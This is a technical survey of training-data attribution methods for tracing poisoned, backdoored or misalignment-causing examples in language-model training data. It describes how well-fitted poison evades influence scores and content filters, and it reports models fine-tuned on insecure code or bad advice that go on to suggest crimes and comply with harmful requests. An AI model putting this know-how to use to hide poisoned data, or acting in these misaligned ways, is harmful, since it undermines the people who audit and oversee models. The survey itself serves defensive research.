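Poisoned examples can rank low in influence because the model has learned them too well. By the chain rule, a training example's gradient is the error in the model's output multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with the parameters. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is $p - 1$. This is −0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5, but only −0.001 for a poisoned token with a probability of 0.999. The poisoned token's derivative is 500 times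 smaller in magnitude, which shrinks the example's influence score.

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls this the low-loss penalty and demonstrates it with a classifier trained on 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. The classifier called every new zero an aeroplane, but labelled new zeros almost at random when trained without the 150 pictures, so those pictures were clearly responsible. Yet influence functions ranked pictures of frogs as the most influential. During training, the loss on the zeros was usually several orders of magnitude smaller than the loss on the other pictures.

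Their remedy, renormalised influence, divides each training gradient by its length:

$$\tilde I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)\rVert}.$$

Suppose the target's gradient is (1, 0) and the Hessian is the identity matrix. A well-fitted poisoned example with a loss gradient of (−0.01, 0) scores 0.01, while an ordinary example with a gradient of (−0.5, 2) scores 0.5. After renormalisation, the poisoned example scores 1 and the ordinary one 0.24. On the pictures of zeros, renormalisation raised the area under the precision–recall curve by a factor of up to 25.

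The best version, called GAS, adds up the cosines between gradients at several points during training. This helps because poisoned examples still have large losses early in training. In a test with a sentiment classifier, Hammoudeh and Lowd planted 50 poisoned examples among 67,349 film reviews. Their procedure removed 99.6% of the planted examples and only 0.02% of the others, or about 13 reviews.

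A low score for a well-fitted example can be correct, because removing one poisoned example changes little if others would have taught the model the same thing. But if the model fits an example closely because it learned to do so from that example alone, the example has high leverage, and the derivative captures only a small part of the effect of deleting it.

*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) gives each example in a group credit for the group's joint effect. The method replaces the training labels with uninformative ones, gradually changes them back to the real labels, and adds up each example's influence along the way. Suppose a single number is fitted to two measurements of 10. The fit is perfect, so the ordinary influence of each measurement is zero. If both measurements instead start at 0 and rise together to 10, each contributes 5 to the final estimate. The method requires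 fitted models at several points along the path, and the result depends on the choice of starting labels.

### Reply length and harmless words

The length of a gradient also depends on the number of tokens in the reply. Suppose the tokens' gradients each have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. For a reply of $T$ tokens, their sum has length $\sqrt{T}$ and their average has length $1/\sqrt{T}$. A 400-token reply therefore has a summed gradient ten times as long as that of a 4-token reply, but an averaged gradient a tenth as long. Li and colleagues averaged over tokens and found that short replies had the largest gradients. They blame this for the poor results of most gradient-based methods, and normalisation did raise TracIn's precision in the top 10.

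Normalisation made no difference to the backdoor results. The poisoned examples in those tests were ordinary instructions with a trigger added and the reply changed, so their gradients were similar to those of clean examples. RepT uses only the end of the prompt and the start of the reply, where the trigger's effect may be easier to detect than in an average over the whole text.

Harmless words in the query can also raise the scores of training examples that merely share its ordinary language. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents DABUF, which uses a different target when harmful replies are long. A moderation classifier first screens the training data, and people check the examples it flags, fewer than 200 in these experiments. The confirmed harmful examples become the target, so the auditor must find some of the poison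 before DABUF can rank the training set by the cosine between each example's gradient and the target's.

In one test, Pan and colleagues hid 97 harmful conversations among about 41,800 examples. DABUF reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.52, and Wildguard, the best moderation classifier, reached 0.45. In a second test, the 65 harmful examples were more explicit, and Wildguard scored 0.86 to DABUF's 0.74. A random ranking would score about 0.002 in either test.

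The model's own outputs worked as queries when they were short. Pan and colleagues trained models to predict people's occupations from 10,000 biographies, plus 150 with a gender bias. With 50 of the models' biased predictions as queries, DABUF scored between 0.47 and 0.53, while comparing general-purpose text embeddings scored 0.09.

### Tracing poison by unlearning

An auditor can also test groups of examples by removing their effect from the trained model. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) did this for image and malware classifiers, starting from one wrong output.

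The method first represents each training example by a gradient that would make the model forget it. This is the gradient of the loss when the example's label is replaced with an equal probability for every class, and it doesn't vanish when the model fits the example well. With ten classes and a prediction of 0.999, the derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted class's logit is 0.999 − 0.1, or about 0.9, compared with −0.001 under the original label.

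The procedure then divides the examples into two clusters with similar gradients. It fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget one cluster while keeping its answers on the rest of the data. If $F$ is the original model, $F^-$ the copy, and $(x_a, y_a)$ the input and the wrong output, the procedure clears the cluster when

$$\ell(F^-(x_a), y_a) \le \ell(F(x_a), y_a).$$

When forgetting a cluster does not make the wrong output less probable, the procedure sets that cluster aside, divides the remaining examples again, and repeats the test until it can't rule out any more groups.

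Shan and colleagues tested their method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong outputs for each. It identified poisoned examples with at least 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall. Plain influence functions stayed below 69% on both measures for a backdoor in a small image classifier. On a larger dataset, the influence calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. High precision matters because the results may lead a company to accuse one of its data suppliers.

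Testing whole groups avoids the masking that occurs when similar examples can replace one another. But the poisoned examples must form their own cluster. In the standard image backdoor tests, they made up 10% of the data. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted were a far smaller share, and splitting the data into two clusters might not separate so few.

### Searching without a known bad output

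An auditor who has a list of suspicious inputs doesn't need to know which one the attacker targeted. Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate scores for every input on the list and look for one with an unusual number of highly influential training examples. They measure how far each score $v_i$ lies from the centre of that input's scores:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{v_i - \operatorname{median}(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $Q$ is a measure of spread with a breakdown point of one half. This puts Hampel's robust statistics to work on the influence scores themselves. In the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1000, the outlier was only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, but by this measure it is about 450 units from the centre.

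This method identified the targets of two kinds of backdoor and a text-poisoning attack almost perfectly. For a harder attack on images, it ranked the true target first about three times out of four. The method can fail when there are very few poisoned examples, when they make up so much of the data that they no longer stand out, or when they are no more influential than clean ones. For a language model, the list must also include an input that sets off the backdoor, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never write one.

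Other methods search the training data directly. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares each training reply with a small reference model's answer to the same prompt. It picks out the replies that differ sharply and groups them by wording. Poisoned replies form tight clusters because they repeat the same malicious output. In translation data, the method found 96–99.8% of the poisoned examples with almost no false alarms, and the retrained models no longer responded to the trigger. The method would be less suited to a backdoor that produced dangerous advice in many different wordings.

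Influence scores can also serve as a first filter. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) ranks a summarisation model's training examples by the absolute value of their DataInf scores, then checks the meaning of only the top 20%. This relies on poisoned examples having unusually large scores. If the model has fitted them closely, their scores may be too small to pass the filter.

### Finding planted examples and finding causes

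Most of these tests measure whether a method retrieves the examples that researchers labelled as poisoned. In their 2024 experiments, Li and colleagues assumed that the 20 harmful examples were the most influential, but they didn't measure the effect of removing each one. The 20 were certainly responsible as a group, because Llama 2 complied with most harmful requests only when its training data included them. But any one of them might have made little difference, and an ordinary text with numbered steps could have made the wording of a harmful reply more probable. A poor retrieval score therefore doesn't prove that a method's influence scores are inaccurate estimates of each example's effect.

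Several experiments show that the number of poisoned examples a method misses may not reflect how much those examples contribute to the attack. In one of Shan and colleagues' tests, the procedure missed about 3% of the poisoned images, mostly ones that contributed little. Removing those images and repeating the attack lowered its success rate by 0.08 percentage points, while removing the same number of poisoned images at random lowered it by 1.02 points.

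Pan and colleagues found a larger difference when they removed the 100 examples each method ranked highest and retrained Llama 3. On the data with 65 explicit examples, DABUF and the moderation classifier Llama Guard each had 57 harmful examples in their top 100. After filtering with DABUF, the model complied with one of 20 harmful test prompts. After filtering with Llama Guard, it complied with ten, the same number as before any filtering. Wildguard's top 100 included 59 harmful examples, and the model retrained without them complied with three prompts. With only 20 prompts and the usual variation between training runs, the difference between one and three could easily be chance, but the difference between one and ten is less likely to be.

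Hammoudeh and Lowd also removed suspicious examples and retrained their models until the known bad output disappeared. This procedure guarantees success on that output, so its effect on other inputs is more informative. Correcting a single output reduced a speech backdoor's success rate on all its targets from 100% to 4.7%, and an image backdoor's from 90.5% to 11.9%. Against the harder image attack, removing an average of 65% of the poisoned examples was enough to correct the known output.

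The methods that failed in 2024 did poorly at measuring effect as well as at retrieval. An auditor who wants to clean the data needs to find the responsible group, and those methods did not find it. When Li and colleagues retrained models on small selections of data for two other tasks, recognising emotions and transforming sentences, models trained on examples chosen by representation similarity were more accurate than those trained on examples chosen by influence. When Luo and colleagues deleted the examples with the most extreme influence scores, the models' behaviour didn't reliably change as predicted.

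Because the methods give different results, the choice of method can determine which data an auditor blames. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports a desired claim and ignore negative results from the others. For example, a company that wanted to clear one of its data suppliers could run both RepT and DataInf, then publish only the ranking in which that supplier's texts came last.

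## What do the scores show when the training data looks harmless?

Fine-tuning can make a model harmful in ways that nothing in its training data suggests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data is called emergent misalignment.

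Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad advice about eight subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

Wang and colleagues compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning and found several directions that had become more active, including one they call a "toxic persona". Adding this direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed the behaviour. They think the model had already learned to represent malicious characters during pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens this representation. If so, a text about brake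 pads can contribute to a reply about robbing a bank, even though they share no subject or wording.

### The limits of content filters

A content filter checks what each training example contains, so it can pass every example in a dataset that makes a model misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The data's creators had already removed overtly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous. Each training run used 5,400 of the remaining examples, and the models still gave misaligned replies 17–35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice.

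*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a more extreme case. The researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though they would look harmless to a reader.

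A filter is also little help if it flags everything. In Paulo and colleagues' study, the moderation classifier Wildguard correctly labelled all the bad advice as unsafe, but those labels don't show whether some pieces of advice did more damage than others.

### Unequal bad advice

Paulo and colleagues tested this by removing a fifth of the bad career advice and fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on the rest. They ranked the 5,900 examples in two ways, by their influence on the graded replies and by the probability of harm that Wildguard assigned to each. For each selection they trained twelve models, one for every combination of four sets of starting values and three orderings of the data. Before fine-tuning, the judge rated more than 95% of the model's replies as aligned.

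| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to Wildguard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to Wildguard | about 47% |

The scores therefore predicted the direction of the change at both ends of the ranking. EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient similarity. An example's length and training loss predicted almost nothing. Repeating some of the remaining examples, so that every model trained for the same number of steps, made little difference.

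But the most damaging fifth accounted for only five percentage points of the misalignment rate, and the filtered model was still badly misaligned. The dataset is highly redundant, since training on a random 5% of it (295 examples) produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of it. Training on only the most influential 5% gave a misalignment rate of 60%, and even the least influential 5% of the advice was harmful on its own, giving a rate of 20%.

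It may seem odd that removing harmful advice can make a model worse. An influence score, however, compares an example with the rest of the dataset. At a minimum of the training loss the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, and so do their scores:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_f(z_i) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta) = 0.$$

Some scores must be negative unless all are zero, even if every example is bad. A piece of bad advice may therefore have a negative score just because it is less harmful than the other examples.

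Suppose a dataset has five equal parts, and that models trained on one part each have misalignment rates of 60%, 50%, 45%, 40% and 20%. Suppose also that training on several parts gives the average of their rates. Training on all five then gives 43%. Removing the worst part lowers the rate to about 39%, and removing the mildest raises it to about 49%. Real training may not average the rates this exactly, but averaging would explain why including the mildest advice reduced misalignment.

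Paulo and colleagues also divided the ranking into ten equal parts and trained a model on each. The misalignment rate was about 20 points above the random baseline for the most influential tenth and 20 points below it for the least influential. The rate generally fell from one tenth to the next, though not at every step, so the scores were informative in the middle of the ranking as well as at its ends.

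The target was calculated from the same 44 questions later used to measure misalignment, which could have made the scores look better than they are. But a target calculated from only 22 of the questions gave very similar results on all 44. Scores based on one type of question, such as everyday personal advice, also predicted misalignment on the other types.

### Telling bad advice from damaging advice

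To give Wildguard a fairer test, Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. Wildguard now separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment at least as much as filtering with Wildguard did. They call the two filters equally effective in one sentence and EK-FAC better in another, and the advantage they report is slight.

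This result still suggests that the examples EK-FAC removed were more damaging than Wildguard's, because EK-FAC did at least as well while leaving slightly more bad advice behind. All of the examples Wildguard selected were bad advice, compared with 96% of EK-FAC's, so bad advice made up 37.5% of the remaining data after filtering with Wildguard and 38.5% after filtering with EK-FAC. EK-FAC's lower AUC partly reflects its different purpose, since an influence score should rank bad advice low if it is harmless in practice.

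The advice at the two ends of the ranking does read differently. One of the ten most influential replies told a landscaper who wanted to become an interior designer to avoid formal education and spend six months watching home renovation shows. One of the ten least influential recommended a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years' experience who had asked for an advanced one.

A language model graded the advice on several properties, and influence correlated moderately with the grades for wrongness and overconfidence. Selecting examples by these grades changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence did, so the grades miss something that matters. Wang and colleagues' results also make the role of wrongness less clear, because subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong advice did. Their grading excluded absurd replies, which were more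 common after training on the obviously wrong advice, and this may explain some of the difference.

Part of the ranking may reflect how well an example teaches a model to give bad career advice, rather than a special tendency to spread misalignment to other subjects. A model trained on the full dataset gave bad career advice about 95% of the time, while one trained on only the least influential fifth did so just under 80% of the time.

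*Concept Influence* also found that examples within one category were unequal, with some producing a higher grade for the harmful trait than others.

### Different models, different culprits

All the Qwen, Llama and OLMo models that Paulo and colleagues tested became more misaligned after training on the bad advice, but the examples scored as most responsible differed from model to model. For the car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was usually between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training explains only part of the difference between models.

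Retraining showed the same pattern. Scores from another model helped to filter OLMo's data, but OLMo's own scores generally worked better. Models from the same family weren't always a good match either. When Qwen 2.5 14B supplied the scores for Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap between removing the most and least influential examples was half as large as with the 7B model's own scores.

An auditor who cannot compute gradients for the car assistant might use a similar public model instead. The resulting ranking could guide a first search, but it would be weak evidence that a particular text had influenced the assistant.

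### Insecure code before and after training

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could connect insecure code to the harmful replies it causes. They used two models that others had trained on the 6,000 insecure examples, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They collected each model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, then measured how closely the gradients of those answers matched the gradients of the insecure examples and of 6,000 similar secure examples.

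An AUC above 0.5 means that insecure examples tended to score higher than secure ones.

| Model that computed the gradients | Source of the harmful replies | AUC before insecure-code training | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

For Mistral, the connection was strong after training and absent before it. Someone screening the code before use, with scores computed from the original model, would have learned almost nothing. For Qwen, the connection was weak even after training. It reversed when the target was Mistral's harmful replies, with secure code scoring higher about three times out of four.

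Some of the separation may also arise because the models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, which can by itself make the gradients differ. Insecure code that the models had never seen would provide a cleaner test. Reddy and colleagues also didn't remove any of the insecure code and retrain, so the AUC shows that the scores can be used to identify the responsible dataset, but not to rank the examples within it by their effect.

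### Filtering a general-purpose dataset

They did retrain in their next experiment, which used Tulu 3, a popular collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, mostly ordinary material such as mathematics, code and conversation. Their target was a set of 43,469 unsafe replies from a separate safety dataset. They computed gradients with a Qwen model of only 0.6 billion parameters and removed the 20% of Tulu 3 most similar to the unsafe replies, about 188,000 examples. They call the remaining data SafeTulu.

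The table shows how often an automated attack made models comply with harmful requests, averaged over three training runs. The judge is a language model that graded each example for unsafe content.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Judge's 20% removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
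| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of up to 22%, which is the relative fall for Qwen and equals 10.7 percentage points. Under a different attack, spread over several turns of conversation, the success rate fell by 3 to 7 points. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and medicine changed little, and some improved.

The benefit depended on the share of data removed. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate fell steadily to 30.3% as that share rose to 20%, but removing 40% brought the rate back up to 39.0%, slightly higher than with no filtering.

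The comparison with the judge is less one-sided than the table suggests. The judge graded examples from 0 to 5, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven quite different parts of the dataset, covering mathematics, code, tables and science. We would expect such uniform rates if nearly all those examples had the same grade and were removed at random. In that case, the judge had identified only about 5% of the dataset as unsafe, and most of its removals were random. When each method removed 10% of the dataset, attack success was 35.0% with the judge and 33.7% with gradients, a difference well within the variation between runs. The gradients had a clearer advantage in that they kept finding examples worth removing after the judge had run out.

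Surprisingly, the examples that Reddy and colleagues removed included about 40% of two subsets made for safety training, twice the overall rate. One removed reply was a plain refusal of a request for illegal material, which ought to make a model safer. The target consisted only of unsafe replies, so a text about a harmful subject could score highly even if it rejected the harm. Larger removals may take out more of these refusals, which could explain why filtering stopped helping at 40% removal, but Reddy and colleagues did not test this.

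Subtracting the gradients of safe replies to the same prompts should reduce this problem. An earlier method by Luxi He and colleagues uses this subtraction, but it lowered attack success less than SafeTulu did in all four models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subtraction, because the earlier method also averaged the unsafe replies into one target, whereas Reddy and colleagues grouped them into clusters.

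Among the harmless-looking examples, the method was more likely to remove calculations interrupted by Python errors, simple requests to write a function, and arithmetic problems told as stories. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but they did not test this by removing each kind of example separately and retraining.

### Words that express too much certainty

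Whole examples may be too coarse a unit for finding what causes emergent misalignment. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, scored the individual tokens in 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice. Their score for a token $y_i$ is the change in its log-likelihood between the original model, with parameters $\theta_0$, and the fine-tuned one, with parameters $\theta_1$:

$$s_i = \log p_{\theta_1}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

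In a Llama model, the top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total positive score, which is calculated without gradients. Medical terms scored low, while words such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe" scored high. These words are also less predictable in context, which could raise their scores. When Masud and Parvez controlled for predictability, the words remained over-represented among high-scoring tokens in Llama, but the effect largely disappeared in Qwen.

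They then trained smaller models on the same advice but left the top 40% of tokens out of the loss, so those tokens served only as context, as in IF-Guide.

| Tokens excluded from the loss | Misaligned replies, Llama | Misaligned replies, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The fall is large, but $s_i$ measures whatever fine-tuning made more probable. It has no target function for harm, so it is not an influence score for misalignment. Excluding the top 40% may therefore have prevented the models from learning much of the bad advice. For Llama, perplexity on unseen bad advice rose from 6.3 to 12.5.

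Masud and Parvez reply that the damage was mostly confined to the targeted kinds of words. Compared with random exclusion, perplexity was 3.7 times as high on words expressing certainty but only 1.3 times as high on medical terms. This supports their view that the tone of the advice matters, though a random selection with equally unpredictable tokens would be a better control. They trained only one model per condition, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

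### Preference pairs

Preference data is also difficult for content filters, because the same two replies can have opposite effects on the model. If one reply complies with a harmful request and the other refuses, the effect depends on which one the training data marks as better.

In a study for Goodfire, Xiao and Aranguri ranked preference pairs by activations instead of influence scores and found many that seemed mislabelled. In the pairs that most closely matched their direction for harmful compliance, the preferred reply typically complied and the rejected one refused. The pairs at the opposite end of the ranking often covered similar subjects, but there the preferred reply refused and the rejected one complied. Swapping the labels on the 30,000 closest matches reduced the harmful behaviour by 78%, while removing those pairs reduced it by 63%. The swap slightly lowered the model's score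 in mathematics.

The replies came from a pool of 20 language models, so Xiao and Aranguri also looked for problematic models. Removing every pair that involved any of four models cut the harmful behaviour by 84%. A company could use such a result to repair its data, but each ranking method picked a different set of four, so the company would have trouble deciding which supplier was to blame.

### Why filtering worked here and failed for abstention

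When Luo and colleagues deleted examples with extreme influence scores, their models did not reliably become more or less willing to decline unanswerable questions. Paulo and colleagues got a different result. Both groups used EK-FAC, so the attribution method alone cannot explain the difference, but their experiments differed in several ways.

| Study | Largest share removed in the main test | Target | Training runs | Training data |
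|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 20% | Graded replies from the model | 12 per condition | 5,900 pieces of bad advice |
| Reddy and colleagues | 20% | Unsafe replies from another dataset | 3 per condition | 939,343 varied examples |
| Luo and colleagues | 2.5% | 300 fixed replies | Same data order throughout | 64,000 general instructions |

The share of data removed is one possible explanation. Luo and colleagues also tried removing 5%, but not 20%. Removing more data doesn't always work, though. When other researchers tried to filter broad habits, such as the use of bold text, out of OLMo 3, removing a quarter of the fine-tuning data generally worked no better than removing data at random.

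Averaging over more runs makes small effects easier to detect. If the misalignment rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points, enough to hide the five-point improvement that Paulo and colleagues found. The difference between two averages of twelve runs has a standard deviation of about 2 points. Deletion may have had a similarly small effect on abstention that variation between runs hid, whereas rewriting the replies had an effect large enough to detect.

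The choice of target may also matter. Paulo and colleagues traced the grades of replies that the model had written, which is closer to the behaviour rate than the log-likelihood of 300 fixed replies. But they didn't repeat the experiment with fixed replies, so how much this choice contributed is unknown. Using the model's own replies can't be essential in every case, because Reddy and colleagues reduced attack success with fixed replies that their models had not written.

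The training data probably explains much of the difference. Fine-tuning on bad advice created a new behaviour, raising the rate of misaligned replies from under 5% to about 45%, and every example taught some version of that behaviour. A general collection of instructions can teach a model many things besides abstention, and the model may already have known how to abstain. The same filtering methods reduced misalignment caused by risky financial advice but failed on OLMo 3's habits, which supports this explanation. SafeTulu is an exception, because filtering Tulu 3 helped even though it is also a broad collection.

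None of these studies independently varied the share of data removed, the target used to score it and the dataset. A direct test could use both the bad advice and the abstention data, remove 2.5% or 20% of each, and score the examples with either a graded or a fixed-reply target. Removing the top-scoring, bottom-scoring or randomly selected examples, with twelve runs per condition, would take 240 training runs, plus 24 on the unfiltered data.

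## Do high-scoring documents contain the source of what the model learned?

An auditor may want to know the provenance of a fact, phrase or trait, meaning which documents the model learned it from, as well as which training examples to remove. For the car assistant, an auditor might claim that the model learned to trust hydraulic jacks from one forum post in its pretraining data. A high influence score for the post only estimates how the target would respond if the post had more weight, so it doesn't establish that the model learned this from the post.

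If a model already knows that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, another sentence saying so has almost no gradient, even if sentences like it taught the model the fact early in training. Documents that don't state the fact can still affect the model's answer. For example, a page of Polish football results makes the word "Poland" more probable in many contexts, including as the answer to a question about Warsaw.

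### Exact text matching

OLMoTrace searches a model's entire training data for word-for-word matches with its reply. To make this fast, Liu and colleagues sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the software can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest matching stretches of the reply and keeps the most unusual ones, about 23 for a reply of 450 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, then ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation.

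The search shows whether the training data contains a given wording, and where. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool displayed documents containing the same words, and a user could open the original web page to check the claim. But if more than ten documents contain a phrase, the tool picks ten at random, so the page a user opens may be neither the original nor the one the model learned the phrase from. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a match as a citation that supports the reply.

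Exact matching fails when the model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace, which searches for exact matches, on code with renamed variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower at ranking the true source near the top than a method that compares fingerprints of the code. Each renamed variable breaks a long match into short fragments that many files share.

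The matching text may also fall mostly outside the part of a reply that an auditor wants to explain. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgements and found 86% of the copied tokens in its intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanations and about 1% in its decisions. Decisions are short, so a small share is expected, but an auditor trying to explain one still has almost no matching text to examine.

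A search can instead compare the model's internal representations of texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training examples whose representations are most similar to the output's, but explicitly does not claim that these examples influenced the output.

### Facts and the passages that state them

Facts are convenient for testing whether a method finds the source of what a model learned, because researchers can check whether a passage states them. Chang and colleagues compared their influence method, TrackStar, with two ordinary search methods, BM25 and Gecko, on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. BM25, a standard formula, scores a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Gecko compares numerical summaries of the texts' meaning. All three methods searched the model's entire pretraining corpus.

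A separate model judged whether each passage supported the fact. Influence was again measured as the rise in the correct answer's probability after one extra training step on each of the top ten passages.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

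Word matching was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but training on TrackStar's passages did much more to raise the model's probability of the answer. A better search for passages that state the fact would not close this second gap. In another test, on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the dataset identified the sentences that state each fact. Training on those sentences raised the probability of the answer by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices.

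However, a passage that taught the model a fact early in training may have no effect when the model trains on it for one extra step at the end. The test also favours TrackStar, whose scores are computed from the same final parameters. Chang and colleagues suspect that TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts because the model learned those facts early.

Many of the influential passages that didn't state the fact could still have helped the model guess it. For a question about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other influential passages were unrelated to the question, such as an announcement for a comics podcast when the question was where Cadillac was founded.

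Auditors usually need to trace wrong answers, but these often had no source. The top ten passages included one that supported the model's answer for only 28.5% of the 1,592 questions it got wrong. Many of those supported answers were defensible, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was comedian. Far more of the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information. The car assistant could likewise recommend working under a jack even if no document in its training data does.

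Influence matched provenance more closely as models improved. TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher for larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, and later in training.

### Procedures instead of answers

A model can also learn a method and apply it to cases it has never seen. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents for two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

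Ruis and colleagues found the answers to factual questions among the 500 highest-scoring documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the larger one, which was given more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, they found the answers 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Answers missing from the sample don't fully explain these low rates, because lower-ranked documents contained steps of the solution for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

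The high-scoring documents often showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating slopes for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that scored highly for one slope question also tended to score highly for others with different numbers.

The 5 million documents were a sample of the pretraining data, so more influential ones may lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider it unlikely that rare documents containing the answers would overturn their conclusion, since many answers in the sample had little influence. But sampling is a serious limitation for a claim about one document, because the auditor hasn't compared that document with most of the alternatives. They also didn't score any fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned models wrote the replies.

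### Training with and without a property

In these studies, researchers judged relevance by reading the passages, but a passage can be influential for reasons that a reader wouldn't notice. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore trained small GPT-2-style models on a full corpus, and counterparts on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a chosen property. The largest models had 356 million parameters and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For the main analysis, the researchers kept only the test items that the full-corpus model got right and its counterpart got wrong, assuming that the removed sentences had made the difference.

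The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts. Each grammatical test paired a correct sentence $s^+$ with an incorrect one $s^-$ that differed in only a word or two. They ranked each training sentence $z$ by its influence contrast,

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-),$$

where $I$ is the normalised influence score on each sentence. They did this for a sample of 5 million sentences and counted how many of the top ten contained the property. The table gives the results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

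| Correct and incorrect example | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the most accurate method for every pattern. TrackStar was the most accurate for facts, but at most 35% of its top ten sentences named both entities in the fact, such as Paris and France. In models trained on Wikipedia, the highest figure was 26%.

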